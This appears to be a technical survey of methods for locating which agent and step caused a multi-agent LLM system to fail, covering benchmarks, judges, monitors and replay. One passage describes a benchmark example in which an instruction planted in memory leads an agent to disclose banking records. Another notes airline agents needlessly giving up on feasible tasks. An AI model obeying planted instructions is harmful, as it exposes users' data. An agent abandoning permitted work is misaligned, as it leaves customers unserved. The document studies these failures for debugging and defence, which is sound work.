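Recording both ends of a channel lets an engineer compare what the sender wrote, what arrived and what the receiver used. If the searcher's page clearly shows "$48 million, first half of 2025", for example, the engineer can check whether the amount and the period both reached the receiver and whether the receiver used them.

| Searcher wrote | Analyst received | Analyst used | At fault |
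|---|---|---|---|
| $48 million for 2025 | $48 million for 2025 | 48 as the full year | Searcher |
| $48 million for the first half | $48 million for 2025 | 48 as the full year | Channel |
| $48 million for the first half | $48 million for the first half | 48 as the full year | Analyst |

The user gets the same wrong brief in all three cases. A trace that records only agents' outputs would show the searcher's mistake in the first row, but it would look identical for the other two because it omits what the analyst received.

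An engineer tracing a fault should generally look for the component that turned a correct input into a wrong output. This includes channels, where the input is the message the sender wrote and the output is the message the receiver got. If the searcher's message is wrong, the engineer should check the searcher's input before attributing the fault to the searcher, since the search tool may have stripped the heading from the page. The engineer keeps working upstream until reaching a component whose input was correct.

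Sometimes the comparison shows no change but the blame is still unclear. If the searcher wrote only "$48 million" and the analyst assumed a full year, the blame depends on which agent was supposed to establish the period. A required message format with the figure, currency, period and source would settle that in advance, and would probably prevent some of these errors.

What the receiver used is the hardest thing to establish, because that happens inside the model. Matching text often works for exact values. In one of their tests, Zhao and colleagues link each value in a tool call to the latest earlier result that contains it. They then sort the values into those from an earlier result, those the user or the system supplied, and those with no source in the run. Matching is less reliable for short numbers, which can match by chance, and it fails when an agent rephrases a requirement.

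### Finding what prompted an action

For free text, an engineer can estimate how strongly each earlier item pushed the model towards its action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, built from 1,351 runs of three existing agent security tests. The runs end in 409 useful actions, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals. Each run is labelled with the one earlier item that mainly prompted the action, such as an instruction, a memory entry, a tool result or a skill description. In one example, an instruction stored in memory leads the agent to disclose banking records several tool calls later.

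The benchmark comes with two simple methods. Let y be the action and c₁, …, cₙ the items before it. The incremental method reveals the items one at a time and scores each by how much it raises the probability of the action:

score(cᵢ) = log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

The leave-one-out method removes one item from the full history and measures how much the probability falls:

score(cᵢ) = log p(y | all items) − log p(y | all items except cᵢ)

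The second score is averaged over the action's tokens. The incremental method ranked the labelled item first in 37% of runs, and leave-one-out did so in 54%.

Both did worse when other steps separated the item from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out was right 85% of the time if the item came immediately before the action, but 37% otherwise. This is probably because later steps repeat the content of earlier ones. If a summary already contains a false instruction, removing the original changes little. The three analysts posed the same problem, since correcting any one of them left the result unchanged.

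Language models drafted and checked the labels, with some human review, and Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some runs allow other plausible answers. They leave teams of agents to future work. In a team, the methods would find only what prompted an action, which may not be the fault. The searcher's message prompted the analyst's calculation in all three rows of the table above, but the searcher was at fault in only one.

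### Common channel faults

Summaries leave things out by design, so an omission is a fault only if a later step needed the missing fact. The trace should record the summary as a separate step, together with its full source text. An engineer can then check whether the fact was in the source, is missing from the summary and would have changed the next decision. The receiving agent's record alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show that anything was left out. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw this kind of loss when price ceilings disappeared between agents.

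Truncation is easier to detect, usually by comparing a message's length when sent and when received. However, the log can also shorten messages, which can look like the same fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, condensed one span from 13,802 characters to a 245-character line before giving the trace to a diagnosing model. They recorded the original length in that line, which is good practice because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the channel or the log cut the text.

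A false tool result can look normal. The tool may have produced it, or something may have altered it on the way to the agent, so the operator needs the tool's own log to tell a faulty tool from a faulty channel. If there is no log, repeating the call or checking a second source may at least show that the result was wrong.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how well language models recognise this and other operating faults from a trace. They planted ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent applications, including altered tool results, oversized responses, delayed messages and tasks sent to the wrong agent. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, correctly identified the kind of fault 24.8% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. No model got both the kind and the location right in more than 22% of cases.

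Showing the model a clean run on the same input helped with some faults. For example, it raised detection of oversized responses by up to 55 percentage points, but did not solve the case of a safety check that wrongly let a request through. Clean runs are also a less reliable reference outside controlled tests, because agents often behave differently from one run to the next.

Delays between agents were hard to see because each recorded duration included both the time in transit and the receiving agent's work. Deliberately adding a delay of about 15 seconds therefore changed the total by anywhere from −3 to +26 seconds. Recording separate times for sending, arrival and reply would fix this.

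Stale memory is a risk wherever several agents read and write the same store. If the analyst reads a sales figure that the searcher has since corrected, the error can be hard to spot because the entry is well formed and was once right. The store should therefore give every entry a version number, and the trace should record which version each agent read. The read was stale if a newer version already existed then; if the correction came later, the memory worked properly and the problem was timing.

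### Stale or missing information

Stale information calls for better memory updates, while missing information calls for a better handoff. Zhao and colleagues tried to use the links between steps to tell the two problems apart. They started with successful runs of software-repair agents, in which each operation on a file was linked to the latest earlier operation on the same file. They imitated stale information by redirecting one link to an older operation, and missing information by deleting one link.

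A stale link reaches further back, while a deletion removes one link. On 166 paired runs, the length of the longest link distinguished the two faults with a ROC-AUC of 0.675, and the number of links did so with 0.566. (ROC-AUC is the chance of ranking a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing.) Ranking steps by link length put the faulty step first 70% of the time when the state was stale, but only 0.5% of the time when information was dropped, which is worse than guessing.

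These figures are weak evidence about real faults. In the untouched runs, every link goes to the previous operation on the same file, so a rule that only flags exceptions to this pattern found all 188 planted faults with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues tested for this themselves and do not treat the results as evidence.

In their second attempt, Zhao and colleagues change an actual value in customer-service runs and then rebuild the links. The 660 runs had 2,077 places to plant a value with no source but only 16 to plant a stale one, all in six runs. They explain that an agent in these runs mostly replaces its own values, so it seldom reads something that another party has since overwritten. Teams with a shared memory should produce more stale reads and would be better for studying them.

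The definitions in the second attempt are more useful than the scores. A stale value matches an older version of an entry, and a value with no source matches nothing earlier in the run. An engineer with a complete trace can look for both directly.

### Storage, privacy and outside components

In many systems, full inputs take far more space than outputs because every model call resends the conversation. Suppose the first input is 1,000 tokens long and each of 40 steps adds another 1,000. The outputs total 40,000 tokens, but the inputs total 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000. Most of that is repetition, so the operator can store each message once and keep a list of the messages each call contained.

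Private data is harder to deal with. Traces can contain users' instructions, confidential business logic and tool outputs. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues used public tasks and a browser without personal data, filtered out file paths and personal identifiers, and inspected every trace by hand before releasing it. An operator with real customers cannot restrict its system to public tasks in this way.

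Removing personal details after publication may not be enough. CatchBench also includes a collection of agent configurations, some of which came with descriptions containing their authors' contact details. Zhao and colleagues removed the descriptions from the current release, but earlier versions remain accessible through the repository's history.

Removing all the text would protect users, but Zhu and Pu's results suggest that it would also remove most of the information needed to attribute faults. A partial solution is to replace each sensitive value with a code that stays the same wherever the value appears. An engineer can then see, without learning either figure, that the one the searcher sent differs from the one the analyst received. This works for names and numbers, but not for reworded sentences.

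Agents run by other companies usually reveal only their replies. The operator can record the exact request and reply, which may show that the fault lies on the other side, but not whether the outside agent, its tools or its memory caused it. The operator also can't see whether the request arrived intact. The other company could help by returning a copy of each request it receives along with the reply. Ordinary software should make the copy, because a language model asked to repeat a message may change it.

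## Finding the responsible agent by reading the trace

The cheapest way to analyse a recorded failure is to have a language model, called a judge, read the trace and identify the agent and step at fault. The judge doesn't need access to the running system, so it can work on old logs and on systems that are expensive to run. Its answer is a guess about which correction would have prevented the failure, and only a rerun with that correction can confirm it.

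### Three ways to question a judge

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who built Who&When, tested three procedures that differ in how much of the log the judge is given before it answers.

The simplest procedure gives the judge the user's task and the whole log in a single model call. The judge then names the responsible agent and the decisive step, and gives a reason for its choice.

In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the task and the first step, then decides whether that step contains the decisive error. If it answers no, it gets the next step as well and decides again. The search ends at the first yes. The judge therefore can't tell whether the team later recovered from a mistake, and if it answers yes too early, it never reads the remaining steps.

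In binary search, the judge reads the full log and chooses the half that it thinks contains the decisive error. It then gets only that half and chooses again, until one step remains. In the seven-step run about company sales, a judge looking for the searcher's mistake would choose steps 1 to 4, then steps 3 and 4, then step 4. The procedure cannot undo a wrong choice, so every choice has to be right. A log of 52 steps takes up to six choices. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six are right only 53% of the time.

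On long logs, the amount of text read differs a lot between methods. If all 52 steps are equally long, the whole-log judge reads 52 steps and binary search reads about 104 in total. The step-by-step judge may have to read 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378, because it rereads all the earlier steps at each new one.

### Results on Who&When

The 184 failures in Who&When come from 127 systems. Magentic-One produced 58 of them, with an average of about 52 steps, and teams that CaptainAgent assembled produced the other 126, with about nine steps each. These are the 2025 results with GPT-4o as the judge, which also had the correct answer to the task:

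| Procedure | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 54% | 13% | 55% | 5% |
| Step by step | 35% | 26% | 34% | 7% |
| Binary search | 44% | 24% | 52% | 7% |
| Random choice | 29% | 12% | 12% | 4% |

The chance levels for steps come from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which calculated them from the lengths of the runs. The whole-log judge was best at naming the agent, but in short runs it was no better than chance at naming the step. In long runs, every procedure was close to chance on the step. Part of the problem was the prompt, since Ma and colleagues got much better answers from the same model by numbering the steps and explaining the annotators' rule.

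Zhang and colleagues also found that the judges' totals over many runs were more reliable than their single verdicts. To see how this can happen, suppose in an invented example that the searcher caused 120 of 200 failures, the analyst 60 and the writer 20. A judge names the right agent half the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. It will blame them for about 80, 65 and 55 failures, which is still the right order, with smaller differences. This depends on the judge's mistakes being spread across the agents. If it instead blamed the writer whenever it misjudged a failure by the searcher or the analyst, because the false sentence appears in the writer's text, the writer would have the highest total, 100.

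Newer models do better than GPT-4o. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, apparently with the step-by-step procedure. They identified the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the long runs, 39% to 36%, is a difference of one run. The improvement over GPT-4o is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

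In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues studied small open models that answer badly when prompted. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the faulty step. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was right on 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best of three prompts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but fails to express it.

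This comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark and could have learned which steps tend to be labelled as the error. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the second step is right in about 26% of the short runs. The long runs are better evidence because always naming the same step is right in at most about 13% of them, and the probe still beat the best prompt by 29% to 7%. Zheng and colleagues also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that locate the error and the parts that write the answer, which raised the same model's accuracy to 30% on the short runs and 11% on the long ones.

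### Tracing how an error spread

A log shows the order of the steps, but the judge has to work out which earlier steps each one depended on. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write down these dependencies before it looks for the cause. The method produces an event dependency graph and then a failure propagation graph.

The dependency graph has an arrow from each step to the later steps that used it. Some arrows follow from the system's routine, such as a tool request leading to a result or an order leading to its execution. The model works out this routine from the log, and an ordinary program applies it to every step. Finding the other arrows requires understanding the text, as when a calculation uses a figure from a web page. For long logs, the model reads one segment at a time in full, along with summaries of the rest.

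The model then goes through every step and lists those that may conflict with the task. For each of these steps, it looks for the source of the problem and checks whether later steps repeated it, made it worse or corrected it. These links form the propagation graph. Finally, the model compares the steps in the graph and assesses whether at each one the agent could have acted correctly and whether the run would then have succeeded.

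In one Who&When run, the team had to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten rankings. WebSurfer retrieved a ranking at step 12, an agent called Assistant compared the two lists at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The propagation graph links these steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table from step 12 shows *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. Assistant put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead, so it missed the sixth shared film. Because Assistant misused correct information from WebSurfer, DeFA attributes the failure to step 16, as the human annotators did.

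Deng and colleagues removed the graphs to test how much they contribute. With the model GLM-5.2, the complete method identified the right step in 53% of the Who&When runs. Accuracy fell to 42% without the dependency graph, 41% without the propagation graph and 36% without either. The most convincing test kept every suspect and its full text but removed the arrows and their explanations, which lowered accuracy to 40%. The arrows therefore seem to do more than help produce a better list of suspects.

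In 17% of the runs, DeFA's final list did not include the labelled step, so the last comparison could not find it. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found only 17% of the labelled steps, though the other methods did worse. It needs about nine model calls per run, which cost little compared with paying an engineer to read a log of that length.

Deng and colleagues also used the diagnoses to revise agents' written instructions for spreadsheet tasks. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with an existing method's diagnoses. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on human labels of the faulty step.

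Some failures leave no chain of false information, because the team just repeats an attempt that doesn't work. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, add a separate search for such loops. Their method, EMFA, starts at the end of the run:

1. A model lists what a successful answer must satisfy, using only the user's request, and finds the step where the failure becomes visible.
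2. It follows the links backwards to collect the steps that contributed to that result.
3. It reads those steps in order and marks where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears.
4. It also looks for loops and finds the step that started or sustained each one.
5. It takes at most two suspects from each search and judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

EMFA beat the previous best step accuracy on Who&When by 3.45 percentage points on the long runs and 4.40 on the short ones. There are 58 long runs, so the 3.45-point gain amounts to two runs and is weak evidence for the loop search. The method has rules for common disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out. Some of its accuracy may come from those rules matching the annotators' judgments, and an operator who judges such cases differently would have to rewrite the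 rules.

### Training a model on replayed and corrupted runs

An operator could also train a small model for attribution, but human labels are scarce. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces labels automatically from both failed and successful runs.

For a failed run, the method restores an earlier step, corrects it and lets the run continue. If the run now succeeds, the corrected step was decisive. For a successful run, the method plants an error at a chosen step and checks whether the run fails. In a successful sales brief, for example, it could replace the full-year figure in the searcher's message with the half-year figure. If the final paragraph then reports a fall in sales, the method labels the searcher's step as decisive.

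The resulting collection, TracerTraj, was used to train AgenTracer-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. During training, the model reads a failed run and predicts which agent and step caused the failure. It is rewarded separately for the correct agent and the correct step, so it earns a partial reward for finding the right agent even when it misses the exact step.

According to figures collected by Naagarajan and Streif, AgenTracer-8B named the right step in 43% of the short Who&When runs when it was given the correct answer to the task, and in 37% when it wasn't. On the long runs, it named the right step in 21%. In 2025, these results were well ahead of those of much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested reach similar or higher figures on part of the same benchmark without special training. The main advantage of a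 small trained model is now probably its lower cost, which matters to an operator with thousands of failures a day.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that trained methods like AgenTracer need either a label for the faulty step or a lot of computation. Automatic labelling removes the human work but needs a system that can be rerun from an intermediate step. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, though AgenTracer's results on the natural failures in Who&When suggest that much of what it learned carries over.

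### A benchmark with planted errors

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) builds a much larger benchmark by planting errors in successful runs. It replays a run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. It keeps a run only if the error makes it fail, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark to train its own method. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs, some with images or video, from 26 existing benchmarks and 15 frameworks.

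Each label in the *whowhen pro* dataset records the step where the error occurred, the kind of error and, in runs with several agents, the agent responsible. The dataset card lists 17 kinds of error, including three coordination errors: poor delegation, failed communication and excessive reliance on other agents. In one of the simpler runs, a single agent in a simulated home has to put two CDs in a garbage can, and the label places the error at step 5.

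In October 2026, Deng and colleagues compared eight methods on all of Who&When and on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. They tested each method with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results across the models.

| Method | Who&When: exact step | Within one step | Within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 15–18% | 46–47% | 61–73% | 68–72% |
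| Step by step | 22–27% | 41–42% | 59–61% | 66–72% |
| Binary search | 32–38% | 45–50% | 61–65% | 64–70% |
| AGENTRX, from Barke and colleagues | 36–40% | 46–52% | 65–68% | 64–69% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 55–57% | 69–72% | 76–80% |

DeFA is clearly the best at naming the exact step, but it has little advantage at getting close to it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the whole-log judge was within three steps of the label more often than DeFA, 73% to 69%. An engineer who plans to read the surrounding steps may be satisfied with the whole-log judge's single call. However, a three-step tolerance is generous for short runs. In a nine-step run, guessing the middle step would be close enough for seven of the nine possible answers.

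Scores differ much more between the benchmarks than between the methods. DeFA scores about 27 points higher on Who&When Pro than on Who&When, and the whole-log judge scores 52 to 56 points higher. About half of the whole-log judge's gap is therefore specific to that method. Much of that half comes from answers exactly one step away from the label, which make up about 30% of its answers on Who&When and about 11% on Who&When Pro. The judge may be miscounting steps, which would fit the improvement Ma and colleagues got from numbering them, or it may be confusing the step that gives an order with the step that carries it out.

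The remaining 27 points probably have several causes, and run length is likely one of the largest. With GLM-5.2, DeFA scored 80% over all 300 runs from Who&When Pro but only 68% on those with six to eight steps. Accuracy generally falls as runs get longer, so many of the 300 must be shorter than six steps. Also, only 89 of the runs come from multi-agent frameworks, so most involve no choice between agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which tests its attribution method on the benchmark, leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

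Label quality also affects scores. A planted error has a known position, and if a run has several acceptable answers, any of them counts as correct. Who&When has one human label per run, and Ma and colleagues doubted about half of the Magentic-One labels they reviewed. Even a perfect judge would lose points wherever those labels are wrong.

The failures also differ. Before the planted error, a run in Who&When Pro was on its way to success, so the judge has to find one wrong step among good ones. The long runs in Who&When each contain several mistakes, some of which are harmless. Planted errors may also stand out because they do not fit the agent's earlier reasoning or style. A judge could then find the error without understanding why the run failed.

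One way to separate these causes would be to compare natural and planted failures of the same length from the same systems. *LongRCA Bench* could supply the natural failures, with 1,140 observed in long tasks in programming and similar work. For now, Who&When probably better predicts how well a judge will do on long runs by a real team, despite its weaker labels. Who&When Pro is more informative about short runs in which one thing went wrong.

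### Scores from position alone

A judge can also score well without reading the trace if the labels tend to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif show this with SILENT-Bench, a collection of silent failures. In each run, one agent handles the requests of a simulated airline or retail customer, and success depends on the final state of a database. In most of the failures, the agent gives up while the task is still possible, either by stopping or by politely handing the customer over to a human.

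A program checks at each point in a run whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the right final state. The decisive step is the one after which this is no longer possible. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such a step. For the others, the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, at or near the end of the run.

Always naming the last step is right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three of the benchmark's five parts, and on all three it beats a GPT-4o judge that reads the whole run. On the other two parts, where agents more often spoiled the database, it is right only 15% and 41% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif also scored simple position rules on 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step. The best rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as the 43% expected from random guessing in such short runs.

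The figure of 66 out of 596 depends on a strict definition that counts a step as decisive only if it makes the goal unreachable. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, giving up can be the decisive error, because the agent might have succeeded if it had continued. The last step is then often a reasonable answer, although choosing it requires no skill.

The judges' poor results also depend partly on how blame is defined. When Naagarajan and Streif told a judge based on Mistral-Small-24B that giving up counts as decisive, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one part of the benchmark and from 5% to 31% on another. Before that, it had mostly looked for an earlier cause. An operator should therefore state the rule for assigning blame in the judge's prompt, especially if agents often give up.

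### A score that corrects for position

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting whatever a judge could have scored from position alone. They call the difference positional lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

Each position rule always names the first, middle or last step. To avoid hindsight, the best rule is chosen on half of the runs and scored on the other half. The difference between the judge's score and that rule's score is also tested to see whether it could be due to chance. On the short Who&When runs, a GPT-4o judge scored 30%, about 14 points more than the 16% from always naming the first step.

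They applied the correction to ten published results on Who&When. The results came from AgenTracer, the original judges, and three other attribution methods, RAFFLES, CORRECT and CHIEF. Six of the ten were clearly better than the best position rule.

| Method | Short runs (best rule: 16%) | Long runs (best rule: 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best original judge | 25%, not clearly better | 9%, worse |
| CORRECT | 38%, better | 17%, not clearly better |
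| AgenTracer-8B | 37% and 43%, both better | 21%, not clearly better |
| RAFFLES | 52%, better | 28%, better |
| CHIEF | not in the comparison | 29%, better |

Several of the long-run results are inconclusive, mainly because 58 runs are too few to establish a difference of five or nine points. On the short runs, always naming the second step scores 26%, slightly more than the original judges' best result. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT beat that rule comfortably.

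The audit includes neither DeFA nor Who&When Pro, but its figures allow a rough check of DeFA's results on Who&When. The best position rules identify the exact step in 20 of the 126 short runs and 7 of the 58 long ones, or 15% overall. DeFA's 49% to 53% is far higher. The whole-log judge's 15% to 18% is hardly better than the position rules, although its near misses show that it gets some information from the text.

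A correction like this could be so strict that no judge passes, so Naagarajan and Streif also tested judges on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution and position is little help. On its school-level problems, a small Qwen judge scored 52%, compared with 19% for the best position-based rule, and it was clearly better than the rule on all four parts of the benchmark. A second judge, based on Mistral-Small-24B, also scored higher on all four, but its lead on two of them could be due to chance. Long agent traces were much harder. On 143 traces from another benchmark, TRAIL, a GPT-4o judge never named the exact step and came within two steps of it 18% of the time.

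The case for reporting the correction is strong because it needs only the labels a benchmark has already published. SILENT-Bench itself is less informative about teams, since its runs are short, involve only one agent each, and use older open models such as Llama 3.1.

### Detecting that a run failed

All of these methods start from a run already known to have failed. When failures are silent, an operator first has to find them. Naagarajan and Streif tested several ways of finding them on 660 runs, only 64 of which succeeded.

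A language-model judge, again based on Mistral-Small-24B, was asked whether each run succeeded. It called 99% of the runs failures, including nearly all of the successes, and the probability it assigned to failure didn't help rank the runs either. This is probably because the conversation often doesn't show the outcome. Some requests need no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite handover as a failed one. A judge that could inspect the database might do much better.

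Their own monitor compares the agent's internal activations with those from successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. Just before each action, it records the activations hₜ in the model's last layer, a list of d numbers. From the successful runs it has the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. The step's score is its typical distance from normal, measured in standard deviations:

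zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

The score for the whole run is the largest zₜ, on the reasoning that a run is only as normal as its strangest step.

| Signal | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Similarity to the text of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Language-model judge | 0.43 |

The activations are the best signal here, but counting steps comes fairly close. In a separate test on failures where no tool had reported an error, the activations scored only 0.62. They also did somewhat worse on wrong answers to arithmetic problems, scoring 0.73 in the largest test. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and it needs a new set of trusted successful runs whenever the agent or task changes.

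With the same agent, text similarity scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.55 when a smaller open model did. A text monitor that works well in a simulation may therefore do much worse with real customers.

Even a fairly good detector produces many false alarms when failures are rare. In one test, a combination of signals caught 63% of failures while flagging 10% of successful runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, this detector would catch about 32 of them and raise 95 false alarms, so only one alert in four would be real. If only ten of the 1,000 runs failed, about one alert in 17 would be real.

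Such a monitor helps people decide which runs to check first. When the task leaves a record outside the conversation, such as a booking or a payment, a program that checks the record is likely to be more reliable than any of these signals.

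## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the run

A judge that reads a trace can confidently name the wrong cause of a failure. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes a model that analysed a failed run of a financial research agent and wrote that fixing a single decision would have corrected every later growth figure. In a second run of the same task, the agent made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks.

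An operator can test such a claim by replay, the technique AgenTracer uses to label its training runs. For the failed sales brief, the operator would restore the recorded run up to the searcher's report, replace the half-year figure of $48 million with the full-year $100 million, and rerun the analyst and the writer as usual. If the paragraph now reports growth of 25%, the searcher's misreading looks like a decisive error.

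One success proves little, because the run might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The operator therefore also needs no-op replays, which start from the same step but change nothing. The effect of the correction is the difference between the two success rates:

effect = success rate with the correction − success rate of no-op replays

### Restoring the steps before the correction

Luan and colleagues built a program called SymTrace to restore a run precisely. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool, the response, and the order of events. It stores these together with the task, the starting state and the settings. To replay the run, SymTrace restarts the agent system from the beginning:

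1. The system runs its normal code until it sends a request to a model or a tool.
2. SymTrace checks that the request has the same content and the same place in the order as the next one on record. If not, it stops and reports where the two runs diverged.
3. If the requests match, SymTrace returns the recorded response without calling the model or tool.
4. At the suspected step, it adds the correction to the request and sends it to the real model.
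5. From then on, every request goes to the live models and tools.

The method requires a record of everything that affected the run, including scheduling decisions, and the code between the calls must always behave the same way when given the same inputs. It doesn't need a saved copy of the agents' internal state, because the same code rebuilds that state from the same responses.

State outside the agent system is harder to restore. A recorded response recreates what an agent saw, but not what the tool did. Suppose an agent creates an order at step 3 and edits it at step 8. A replay from step 6 returns the old message that the order exists, but the order isn't in the database, so step 8 fails for a new reason. The operator has to restore a snapshot of the database, or reset it and repeat step 3. Neither is possible for an email that has reached a customer, so systems that send real emails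 or payments need a simulated copy for replays. Luan and colleagues didn't exclude failures that depended on outside state, which may explain some of the variation in their replays.

Even in a simulation, it can be hard to tell whether a replay is faithful. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by executing the agent's recorded code again without calling a model. In 42 cases, the printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched the original run. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched.

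Most of the 29 mismatches in the first test were harmless. In 25 of them, the replay first differed in a message about when a login token expired, and 24 of those replays ended with the same database contents and test results when Liu and Lu let them finish. The other four mismatches involved real differences in the database.

Two replays can also pass every check and still differ from each other. In one case, two replays of the same run both matched the original, but one had reused a single login token and the other had created 20. Liu and Lu then added the same few commands to both, to log out of the current session and then write to a playlist with the first token. The write failed in the replay with one token, because logging out had cancelled that token, and succeeded in the other.

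Corrected and no-op replays should start from the same restored state. Any flaw in the restoration will affect both groups, so it is less likely to look like an effect of the correction.

### Turning a diagnosis into an experiment

DoVer, the debugging method from Ma and colleagues, gets its suspects from a judge and then tests them. It has four stages:

1. A model splits the failed run into attempts, each of which starts with a new plan.
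2. A judge names a suspected agent and step in each attempt and gives a reason.
3. A model turns the diagnosis into an edit of one of the orchestrator's messages, which either clarifies an instruction to another agent or revises the plan.
4. The system restores the run up to that message, applies the edit and continues. It does this three times for each edit.

Splitting the run lets DoVer test several suspected causes, which helps because each attempt can contain its own decisive error. Ma and colleagues tested the method on Magentic-One, using web research tasks from AssistantBench and GAIA. They also tested it on a team of agents built in AG2, another agent framework, using maths problems from GSMPlus.

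| Tasks | Edited attempts | Replays that succeeded | Diagnoses confirmed | Refuted | Partly confirmed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 4% | 67% |
| GAIA runs from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 5% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 13% | 29% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

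The success rates of 18% to 28% on Magentic-One and 49% on AG2 are percentages of replays of edited attempts, not of failed tasks, so a task with four attempts counts four times.

A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two replays but make little or no progress. By these rules, DoVer confirmed or refuted about 30% to 60% of the diagnoses on Magentic-One. In one refuted case, the judge's diagnosis was that WebSurfer had failed to find a file of train data. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which WebSurfer had already opened, and the run failed again.

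Most inconclusive tests came from agents that didn't or couldn't follow the edit, so an inconclusive test can still reveal a missing tool. For example, one edit told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues gave it a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved how it handled PDFs, DoVer repaired three of the previously inconclusive cases.

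One weakness of the experiments is that the model that writes the edits has the correct answer to the task, which an operator investigating a new failure usually doesn't have. An edit could include information from that answer, and the run might then succeed even if the diagnosis was wrong.

The other weakness is that Ma and colleagues report no no-op replays. If a run has a probability p of succeeding without any change, a useless edit would pass the two-out-of-three test with probability

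3p² − 2p³

This is 35% if p is 0.4 but only 0.3% if p is 0.03, so a confirmed diagnosis is convincing only for runs that rarely recover by themselves.

### Success by chance

Luan and colleagues also used SymTrace on SymFail, their dataset of 536 annotated failures. Replaying from the faulty step reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for rerunning the whole task. The failure came back in all three tries in 52% of cases with replays and 41% with plain reruns.

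Replays don't reach 100% because everything from the faulty step onwards runs live. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many. In 71% of cases, the fault came so early that SymTrace restored only two or three steps, and replay's advantage over a plain rerun was 10 percentage points. The advantage was 26 points when SymTrace restored at least nine steps, so replay should be more useful for long runs.

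When a failure doesn't come back, the new run often fails in some other way. This is why whole-task reruns repaired so few failures even though many reruns didn't reproduce the original one:

| Method | Tries | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole task | up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Rerun after the system reviews its failed answer | up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | up to 3 | 3.7% |
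| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a suspicious step with a targeted instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

In the targeted method, fixed rules and a judge check each step as it finishes for signs such as a violated constraint or an action that contradicts the plan. If a step looks suspicious enough, SymTrace restores the run to that point and adds an instruction suited to the problem. This repaired 108 failures, while the best whole-task method repaired 37, even with up to three tries.

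The comparison with random steps shows that replay alone does not produce the improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right step and how much from the instruction. To separate the two, Luan and colleagues would also have to replay from the suspicious step without an instruction.

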